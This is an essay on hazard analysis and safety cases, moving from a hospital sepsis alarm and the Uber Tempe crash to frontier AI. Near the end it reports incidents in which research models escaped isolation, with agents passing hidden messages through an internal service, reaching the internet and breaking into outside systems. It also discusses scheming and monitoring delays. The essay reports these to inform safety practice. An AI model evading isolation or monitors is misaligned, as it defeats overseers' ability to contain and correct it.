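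It worked less well when the two sides had to judge the model's warning itself. A physician might see no reason to treat a patient with normal blood pressure. One nurse thought physicians missed the point, which was to catch sepsis before the patient became unstable. Somebody who understood the model well could have discussed how often it was right about patients who still looked healthy. The physician might reasonably still have waited, because four out of five red cards were false alarms.

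The nurses' standing with physicians seems to have mattered at least as much as their knowledge of sepsis. The nurses knew a great deal about sepsis on the first day, but their first calls were the hardest because the physicians did not know them. One nurse said it would be difficult to press a physician to start antibiotics, "because we don't work with them". Another never argued when a physician was not worried, because the physician had seen the patient and not just a screen. Calls became easier as the two groups got used to each other and the department's medical and nursing directors explained the programme again. The nurses were also learning during those months, so the interviews do not fully show how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity.

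A hospital could separate the effect of nurses' relationships with physicians from the effect of their fluency in machine learning. Some rapid response nurses will have worked in the emergency department before, so physicians there will know them. The hospital could use its existing records to check whether those nurses' calls led to faster treatment than calls from equally experienced strangers about similar patients. If they did, relationships would be the more likely explanation. To measure the value of fluency, the hospital could teach a randomly chosen half of the nurses how the model behaves and where it tends to fail, then see whether physicians respond differently to their calls.

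## How machine learning teams take up hazard analysis

The nurses at Duke discovered many weak points in their sepsis alarm only by using it. Hazard analysis means looking for such weak points on paper, before anyone depends on a system. Safety engineers have several methods for this. Rismani and colleagues chose two well-established ones when they asked people in the AI industry whether safety engineering could help them.

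### Scoring the ways a part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Engineers list what each part has to do and how it could fail to do it. They then give each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect would be, how often its cause is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect in time. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number (RPN):

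RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Engineers deal with the highest numbers first. They have used the method on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. For the ward alarm, one row might look like this, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure | Effect | Cause | Current control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model each patient's latest blood test | The model gets an old result | The alarm misses a deteriorating patient | The laboratory's data feed stops | Staff check the feed once a week | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

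If the developers add a warning that appears as soon as the feed stops, the detection score might fall to 2 and the RPN to 54.

The direction of the detection scale is easy to get wrong. In usual engineering practice, a failure that is harder to detect gets a higher score because it is more dangerous. In Rismani and colleagues' summary of FMEA, the scale runs from least to most likely to be detected, but a high RPN still means a high risk. On that reading, the stopped feed might score 3 for detection before the warning and 9 after it. Its RPN would rise from 81 to 243, so the repair would appear to increase the risk. The wording is probably a slip, but a team that learned FMEA only from this summary could rank some of its problems backwards.

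Very different failures can also have the same RPN. A fatal failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect (10 × 2 × 3) gets 60, and so does a minor one that is more common and slightly harder to detect (3 × 5 × 4). Because FMEA examines a system part by part, engineers have to work out for themselves how working parts could combine to cause harm. No part's entry would include the ward manager who lengthens the time between rounds because the alarm works well.

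### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts with the losses people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller in this diagram can be a person, a program or a government agency.

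For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The controller might not give it, might give it when it causes a hazard, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things. STPA does not involve scoring how likely they are.

*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective control, based on Leveson's work. Controllers have to know the goal and the safety limits, be able to influence the system, understand how it behaves and be able to observe its current state. If one is missing, the analyst has a likely cause of an unsafe command.

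### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

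| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
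| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the record of where the object had been. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

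About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that only emergency braking could prevent. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or the braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently, so it had programmed the software to hold back its braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres.

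When that one second ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach the permitted maximum, more time than remained when the software first detected the emergency.

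The Volvo also had factory systems that could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's car switched them off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British track test, the same model of car avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

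The operator was supposed to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

### Working through the crash with STPA

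The NTSB's findings can fill in the four steps of STPA, although the NTSB did not use the method. The loss to prevent is the death or injury of anyone on the road. The hazard is that the car gets too close to a person to avoid hitting them.

In the control structure, Arizona sets conditions for Uber, and Uber's managers supervise the operator and approve the software. The operator can override the software, which controls the steering and brakes. Each level also needs feedback. The software needs sensor data, the operator needs a view of the road, managers need to know what the operator is doing, and the state needs to know how Uber manages its risks.

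| Controller | Command | What made it unsafe in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake hard | It did not give the command |
| Driving software | Alert the operator | It gave the alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Volvo's factory system | Brake hard | It was switched off |
| Operator | Take over | She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it |
| Uber's supervisors | Correct operators who look away | They rarely checked the videos |
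| Arizona | Require a plan for managing risk | It had no such requirement |

The search for causes then goes beyond the phone. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars.

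A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors usually watched the videos only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, and investigators learned that the state had collected no safety information from the companies.

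The driving software reported no sensor or system failure on this trip, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed the problem. A more careful FMEA could have listed "classifies a pedestrian as something else". The engineers would then have had to score how hard this error was to catch, and anyone who counted on an attentive operator would have given it a low score. STPA includes the operator in the system under analysis, so the analyst has to explain how the operator might take over too late.

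This comparison benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 2017 would have found many other possible unsafe commands and might have given these little attention.

### Mistranslated or missing

Some people at Uber already knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered it. Yet the software did not allow for it. The trainers' knowledge may never have reached the developers, which would be a failure of translation. Or the developers may have known that people jaywalk and decided to leave those cases to the operator. The NTSB does not say which happened.

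The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the Advanced Technologies Group had a technical System Safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

The decisions about braking, factory systems and staffing each removed a protection that the others relied on. The software depended on the operator in an emergency, the operator no longer had a colleague in the next seat, and the factory brakes could not back up either the software or the operator. Someone needed to consider these decisions together, but Uber had not made that anyone's full-time job.

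Incentives also contributed. Uber wanted more cars on the road, and its managers knew from the 18 violations that some operators used their phones. They may have underestimated how hard it is to watch a system that nearly always works, but they didn't need safety engineering translated for them to know that operators could be distracted. On this evidence, the missing safety role explains more than a misunderstanding between disciplines does.

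The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and attributed both to a poor safety culture. It also cited insufficient state oversight and the pedestrian's unsafe crossing while impaired by drugs.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It restarted nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had removed the one-second delay, and the software could now brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Braking could build up four times as fast, reaching the old maximum of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds. The software also kept an object's history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

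Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so the factory systems could stay on. A new camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

The company also created a safety department and made its operational safety team independent of the people developing and testing the software. It hired managers with long experience in safety, one of them from aviation. They expected it to take four or five years to set up a full safety management system, with regular procedures for finding and controlling risks.

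Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle unfamiliar dangers, because the developers had already studied this crash closely. The radar change is more revealing, because Uber solved within nine months a conflict it had previously handled by switching off the factory brakes. Low priority had probably been as much of an obstacle as technical difficulty.

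### What practitioners liked, and what stopped them

Most AI teams have not had an accident investigation to force such changes on them. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022 about how they managed risk. The participants worked on social and ethical risks, such as discrimination, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so their answers about the two methods were first impressions.

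Participants' existing work mixed literature searches, brainstorming and tests that engineers designed from scratch for each project. A product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm, while engineers often thought in terms of failure. Participants appreciated the fixed steps of FMEA and liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose.

They also saw where the methods fitted badly. One research scientist said that the functions of a large model are spread through it without clear boundaries, which would make it hard to list parts for an FMEA. Another said that some risks could be 10 percent likely or 90 percent likely, in which case an occurrence score would be little more than a guess. Both methods also depend on knowing how people will use a system, but a general-purpose model has many possible uses.

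The way the companies worked was a bigger obstacle. Research teams got credit for publishing papers and product teams for launching products, so work that delayed either was hard to justify. A research manager described having a month to create a dataset for testing. One product manager said that FMEA and STPA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and that companies would need to hire a different kind of person. Even people who understood STPA could lack the time to use it and the authority to act on what they found.

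The interviews cannot show how well the practitioners would have used either method, because they talked through the steps without completing an analysis and ran out of time to discuss the last step of STPA properly. Collins warns that a clear explanation can leave people feeling they understand more than they do. Practitioners who liked a five-minute account of hazard analysis might still struggle to find the hazards in a real product.

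An earlier study of eight participants by Martelaro and colleagues reached less hopeful conclusions. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary, it found that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems. The obstacles included a lack of incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate how much work a robust system needs. Martelaro and colleagues still thought that practitioners needed some framework for managing risk. Both studies found that pace and incentives were obstacles, though they differ on how well the tools fit, so better teaching materials alone are unlikely to bring hazard analysis into these companies.

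### Dutch public services

Delfos and colleagues also found gaps in government, where launch dates should matter less. They interviewed twelve Dutch professionals from ten public organisations that either used machine learning or supervised its use. They asked broadly about risks and how to reduce them, then compared the answers with the ideas behind system safety.

The interviewees knew about many of the causes that an STPA analyst would look for, such as unclear responsibilities, poor data and staff who did not feel free to criticise a system. One described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. The organisations involved did not discover until they met that the one receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that had issued it. Another interviewee warned that when several people share responsibility, each may think that "it will probably be all right".

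The interviewees did not mention explicit safety goals and limits, a structure for controlling safety, or the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. These gaps were central to the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber's protections had weakened as it removed people and systems, and no one was responsible for keeping track of overall safety.

But people can know about something without mentioning it in an interview, and nobody asked these professionals directly about system safety. Delfos and colleagues also used system safety concepts to sort the answers from the start, which made the answers more likely to seem to fit those concepts. It would be more informative to ask each organisation to draw its own control structure, then check the drawing with the people who appear in it.

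### STPA for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) have published frameworks for managing risk. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but described no structured method for finding hazards. Mylius then applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company puts safeguards around a model it does not trust. In Mylius's view, the analysis found causes of harm that a less structured approach might have missed. Such an analysis could therefore help a company check whether its safety case omits any hazards.

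The demonstration partly addresses practitioners' doubt that anyone could divide a large model into functions. An analyst can diagram the people, filters, monitors and shutdown procedures around the model without breaking down the model itself. But an advocate of the method carried out the demonstration on a scenario from a research paper, and it does not show that any AI company works this way.

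Mylius also cites a pilot inside Google, where two engineers used STPA part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is closer to everyday use, since it involved a real service and modest effort. But the pilot was about keeping a service running, not harm from AI. Neither the pilot nor the interviews shows how many AI teams use FMEA or STPA routinely.

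### When an AI writes the first list

If lack of time is the obstacle, language models could help by drafting the analysis. Mylius suggests that they could take over more of the experts' work. But Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI draft may stop looking for hazards that are not in it.

A language model might list missing data, a network failure and a page sent to the wrong nurse as hazards for the ward alarm. A safety engineer checks every entry and corrects one. But nothing in the list prompts the engineer to ask whether staff will change their rounds once they trust the alarm.

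Siddique gives four reasons for this narrowing. The draft suggests what kind of hazard to look for, and checking the draft takes time that the engineer could have spent searching. Engineers may also doubt a hazard that they found but the AI did not. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the deadline.

Siddique combines these effects in a mathematical model. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and an AI would find 65. In Siddique's example, the four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find anything else to 80, 30, 70 and 60 percent of what it would otherwise be. Together they leave about a tenth:

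0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer would normally find 85 percent of the 35 hazards the AI missed, but now finds only 3, or about 9 percent. The final list has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer writes a list first and the AI then suggests additions, the total in the model is about 90.

Siddique chose these numbers for illustration and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model gives 88 hazards when people and an AI work separately and then merge their lists, but that figure assumes three engineers, while the 68 assumes one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84, slightly fewer than the engineer would find alone. Siddique also states that starting from an AI draft does no damage only if the draft contains at least 74 percent of the hazards, but the formula gives 84 percent with the example's numbers.

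Direct evidence is limited. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on work beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants are not safety engineers, but the result shows that AI help can make skilled people worse at a task. In another study Siddique cites, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction.

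Newer models are better than the ones in these tests, so their drafts may well contain more of the hazards. In Siddique's model, starting from a draft would do no damage if the draft contained enough of them. But engineers might check a better draft less carefully, just as operators monitor automation less closely when it rarely fails. And nobody can calculate what share of the hazards a draft contains, because there is no complete list to compare it with.

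Siddique's comparison also assumes a skilled engineer with enough time to work alone. Many of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed had neither the training nor the time. For a team that would otherwise do no hazard analysis, an AI draft that lists 65 of 100 hazards could be a real improvement, as long as nobody mistakes it for a finished analysis. That mistake is easy to make because an AI's table can look the same as one that experienced engineers worked out themselves. To tell them apart, an assessor could ask for the list the engineers wrote before they opened the draft.

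## How the safety case was carried over to frontier AI

A hazard analysis lists dangers and controls, but somebody still has to decide whether the controls are good enough. In several industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. AI researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and leading AI companies have since included them in their policies. Some safety engineers think the AI versions leave out important parts of the method.

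### From reactors to AI models

Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method belongs to a style of regulation in which the regulator sets goals, such as asking a company to show that a pipe will hold, instead of writing detailed rules about the pipe's thickness. After the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea, regulations from 1992 required operators of offshore oil platforms to produce safety cases. Carmakers, health services and managers of high-rise buildings now use them too.

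Two papers from 2024 became the usual references on safety cases for AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues introduced the safety case as a method that six British industries used to present evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also pointed to the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. They suggested that developers could use tests to argue that the models of that time were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, developers would have to argue that safeguards worked or that the model would not use its abilities to do harm.

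In the same year, the British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research topic. Its researchers have since published outlines of what a safety case might contain. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and the International AI Safety Report took its definition of a safety case from the two 2024 papers.

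### The parts of a safety case

A small case for the ward alarm might cover what happens if the laboratory's data feed stops at night. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the feed stops at night, nurses will check every patient within 45 minutes |
| Context | A ward with 24 patients and three nurses on duty |
| Evidence | In 50 tests, a warning appeared on the ward screen within one minute. A check takes a nurse five minutes |
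| Argument | The warning tells nurses to check everyone by hand, and three nurses can do 24 five-minute checks in 40 minutes |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Fifty successful tests of a warning, for example, do not show that anyone will reach the patients in time. Once the developers write the argument down, a night nurse can object that one of the three nurses is often busy with an emergency. Two nurses would need an hour, so the claim would be false even though all the test results were correct.

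Safety engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service, because the context can change. If a hospital using the system cuts its night shift to two nurses, for example, somebody has to reopen the case. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for goals, arguments, context and evidence. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

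### A test result with no argument

Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for showing that a frontier AI model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. According to Feakins and colleagues, the template includes the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and places evidence directly beneath it, with no argument connecting the two.

Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking tasks and fails them all. To support the claim with this result, the developer would have to argue that the tasks were at least as easy as a real novel attack, that the testers gave the model tools as good as an attacker's, that the model was trying, and that 40 attempts were enough. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing all 40 (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45), but an attacker who ran it 1,000 times could expect about 20 successes.

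Safety engineers would also question the words "no risk", since a safety case normally argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both faults are fairly easy to fix on paper, and one claim in one template does not show that every AI safety case has the same gap. But people who had learned the notation without much practice using it to challenge a design would probably leave out arguments in this way.

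An argument from inability has since become harder to make. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and either requires a longer argument than showing that the model failed a hacking test.

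### The wider critique from York

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Clymer and colleagues address the decision to deploy a model for a set period, though they say their framework could also apply to training. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design. Engineers do test whether propellers survive bird strikes, but no aviation company could make its safety case by showing that its test planes had not crashed.

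For an AI model, the earlier decisions include what to leave out of the training data, such as material about chemical or biological weapons, and whether to build a type of model that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. A developer who first considers these questions at release has already made the expensive choices.

The AI Security Institute's more recent work does discuss development, but it proposes separate safety cases for parts of the process, such as the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues fear that this will hide how the parts affect each other. Their objection seems too strong, because their own example divides its argument into development, deployment and what comes after, and separate cases do no harm if somebody also makes an argument about the whole process.

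Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, because a fixed rule cannot take account of each system's setting. Fixed forms can weaken other shared documents in a similar way. But flexible arguments also have a drawback, since a regulator has to judge each one and a company can press for leniency. Feakins and colleagues do want industry standards for particular AI hazards, like the safety levels that carmakers use. Both sides therefore accept that some standards are needed, but they disagree about how much a standard should settle.

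The treatment of hazards is a more serious gap. In safety engineering, engineers make the safety case after they have searched for hazards, assessed each one and decided how much risk to accept. Clymer and colleagues instead start with catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who would decide. A safety engineer would treat the model as a hazard from the start and use the size of the possible harm to decide how urgently to deal with it. Methods such as STPA and FMEA could supply the missing list of hazards.

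A company with limited staff has good reason to put catastrophes first, but it then risks ignoring minor incidents that have the same cause as a major one.

The last part of the critique concerns security. Safety engineering has mostly dealt with accidents, and security with people who attack a system on purpose. Researchers have tried to bring the two together, but Feakins and colleagues say one AI paper's "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. An argument that a pump fails once in 10,000 hours does not hold against an attacker, who looks for the condition that makes the pump fail and creates it every time.

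AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers lose this justification if they abandon those industries' methods. Strictly, this would follow only if AI researchers had adopted none of the methods, and they have adopted some, including the notation and the demand for evidence. Feakins and colleagues also do not compare accident rates with and without safety cases, so they show more clearly that AI researchers departed from established practice than how much this reduced safety.

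### What older industries do not have to deal with

Buhl and colleagues described their method as early-stage and said it needed more research and investment before anyone could establish best practices. Later work from the AI Security Institute lists open problems, including which notation to use and what the main claim should be. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI researchers did not present their method as finished, and they credit the field with rigorous testing methods.

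Frontier AI also lacks some of what makes safety cases persuasive in other industries. An aircraft manufacturer can draw on decades of accident reports and on parts whose behaviour changes little from one aircraft model to the next. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives this as the reason safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

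Mixing safety and security is also more defensible than the critique suggests. Unlike a wing, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, and the people who use it may be trying to make it do harm. A developer who left deliberate attacks out of the safety case would omit some of the most important hazards. Critics can fairly object that methods for accidents may not work against attackers, but that is a reason to develop new arguments rather than to keep the two subjects apart.

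Some of York's own proposals run into the same difficulties. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle helps when even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to carry infinite weight. But if the possible loss is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to reducing its chance, so a company following the principle could never stop unless somebody put a finite limit on the risk.

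In tests, a training method reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They also describe this result as an implicit argument about risk. Treating the test rates as the risk in use requires an argument that the tests resemble use and that the model did not notice it was being tested. They found this kind of link missing from the cyberattack template.

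The example safety case covers scheming and weapons of mass destruction, and supports its claims with published research on AI models in general. It shows how to structure an argument that covers a system's whole life, but not that a company could complete one for a particular model.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Safety engineers have long argued about whether safety cases work. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, said in a later speech, *Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), that the military had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case in 2004 and 2005, and that the safety case declared the aircraft safe while missing obvious risks.

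Haddon-Cave blames a culture of "paper safety". The documents were long and obscure, their writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and the people who operated it had too little input. Auditors checked whether everyone had followed the process. His review recommended renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", so that writers would think about what could go wrong.

Haddon-Cave's proposal for risk cases changed when it was applied to AI. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers of an AI system could consider a risk case alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's rejection does not show that the idea is bad, though. A second team paid to argue that the Nimrod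 was dangerous might have found the risks that the first team missed.

Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* says that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. It also says that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. AI companies that adopt safety cases can expect both problems, probably with fewer experienced inspectors.

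In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) doubts that companies should make safety cases their main public document. Greenblatt argues that a researcher who has to write a case for safety will start to think like an advocate. The company probably would not stop if the case turned out weak, so there would be pressure to make it look strong. Greenblatt prefers a risk report that collects evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it.

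One objection is that risk reports demand too little of developers. A company that cannot make a safety case for its model should not proceed, but a company writing a risk report might proceed because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, and the company controls most of the evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that calling a safety case poor would move anyone to act. Greenblatt would still let a company include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

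Feakins and colleagues think this objection supports their view, because a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of the objection, since a company under pressure to release a model could maintain a document for years and still slant every version. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay at the Redwood Research blog made a similar point against it, doubting that a new name would get researchers to write more about extreme dangers. Neither proposal works unless someone outside the project can reject the document.

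Anthropic now publishes risk reports, the first of which was 104 pages long. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, the report informs decisions about releasing models but does not automatically force one. The commentary also criticizes the omission of some risks and proposes a section explaining why the company left them out. Such a section would partly serve as a hazard list, because it would show readers where the company's analysis ended.

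### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

OpenAI had accepted part of the whole-life argument before the York critique appeared. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards during development once a model reached a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Below that level, the framework mainly restricted deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, still applied mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

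In July 2026, a research model broke out of its isolation during a cybersecurity test. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents that were supposed to be separate left each other messages in an internal service for storing software components. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a safety case written for release would have come too late or never. The model had not triggered the rule about safeguards during development either, because the first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, in September.

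eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback, and began rewriting its safety rules. In September, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

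OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the resulting system, in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | The model's alignment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
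| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, filters, and investigation of misuse after the event |

The added review before staff use is important because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a mistake can do damage long before any customer sees the model. OpenAI tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

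A second incident shows why a safety case has to change during a system's life. On 20 September, a model in training got past its isolation through a fault in the service that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. If OpenAI's safety case had claimed that staff would stop any escape before it could do harm, the incident would have supported the assumption that escapes are detected quickly but badly weakened the claim that staff would stop them in time.

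OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. A detected connection to the internet now stops the job automatically, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes address the two-and-a-half-hour delay. If noticing an escape still took 15 minutes, a fast model could do a great deal before anyone ordered a halt, so a good safety case would also need an argument about those 15 minutes.

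This system answers much of the criticism about release because it covers training, staff use and what happens afterwards. But it starts with training, as the title of OpenAI's account indicates. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start earlier, with the choice of data and design, and to continue until the model goes out of service. A series of reviews can also fall short of a safety case. Reviewers might accept many good test results at each stage without anyone writing down why they are enough, or noticing that the argument for staff use depends on an assumption from training that no longer holds.

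### Borrowed words and borrowed methods

AI developers adopted the vocabulary of safety cases faster than the method, but misunderstanding explains only some of the gap. The claim with no supporting argument looks like a translation error, which an experienced safety engineer could have pointed out in one meeting. The confusion then spread to people who had learned about safety cases second-hand. Feakins and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues took British military standards to mean that a developer needs only to confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". But under those standards, work on safety should continue until the equipment is retired.

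*Clear, Compelling Arguments* tries to repair this by matching terms. It pairs AI researchers' "threat model" with engineers' "hazardous event", and the capability levels in company policies with the safety levels that engineers set for equipment. It also suggests that AI companies are already close to keeping hazard logs, because they publish test results and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. This last comparison is generous, because a hazard log can be linked to a system that assigns someone to deal with each hazard, while a system card describes a model at the time of release.

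Explanation would not have fixed the remaining problems. OpenAI's 2025 framework shows that the company already understood why development might need safeguards. OpenAI made its biggest changes after a model had broken into another company's systems, and no one had to translate the idea of a whole-life safety case first. Before July, strict isolation would have slowed research to prevent an accident that had not yet occurred. Accidents also led to changes at Uber, after the crash in Tempe, and in the offshore industry, after Piper Alpha.

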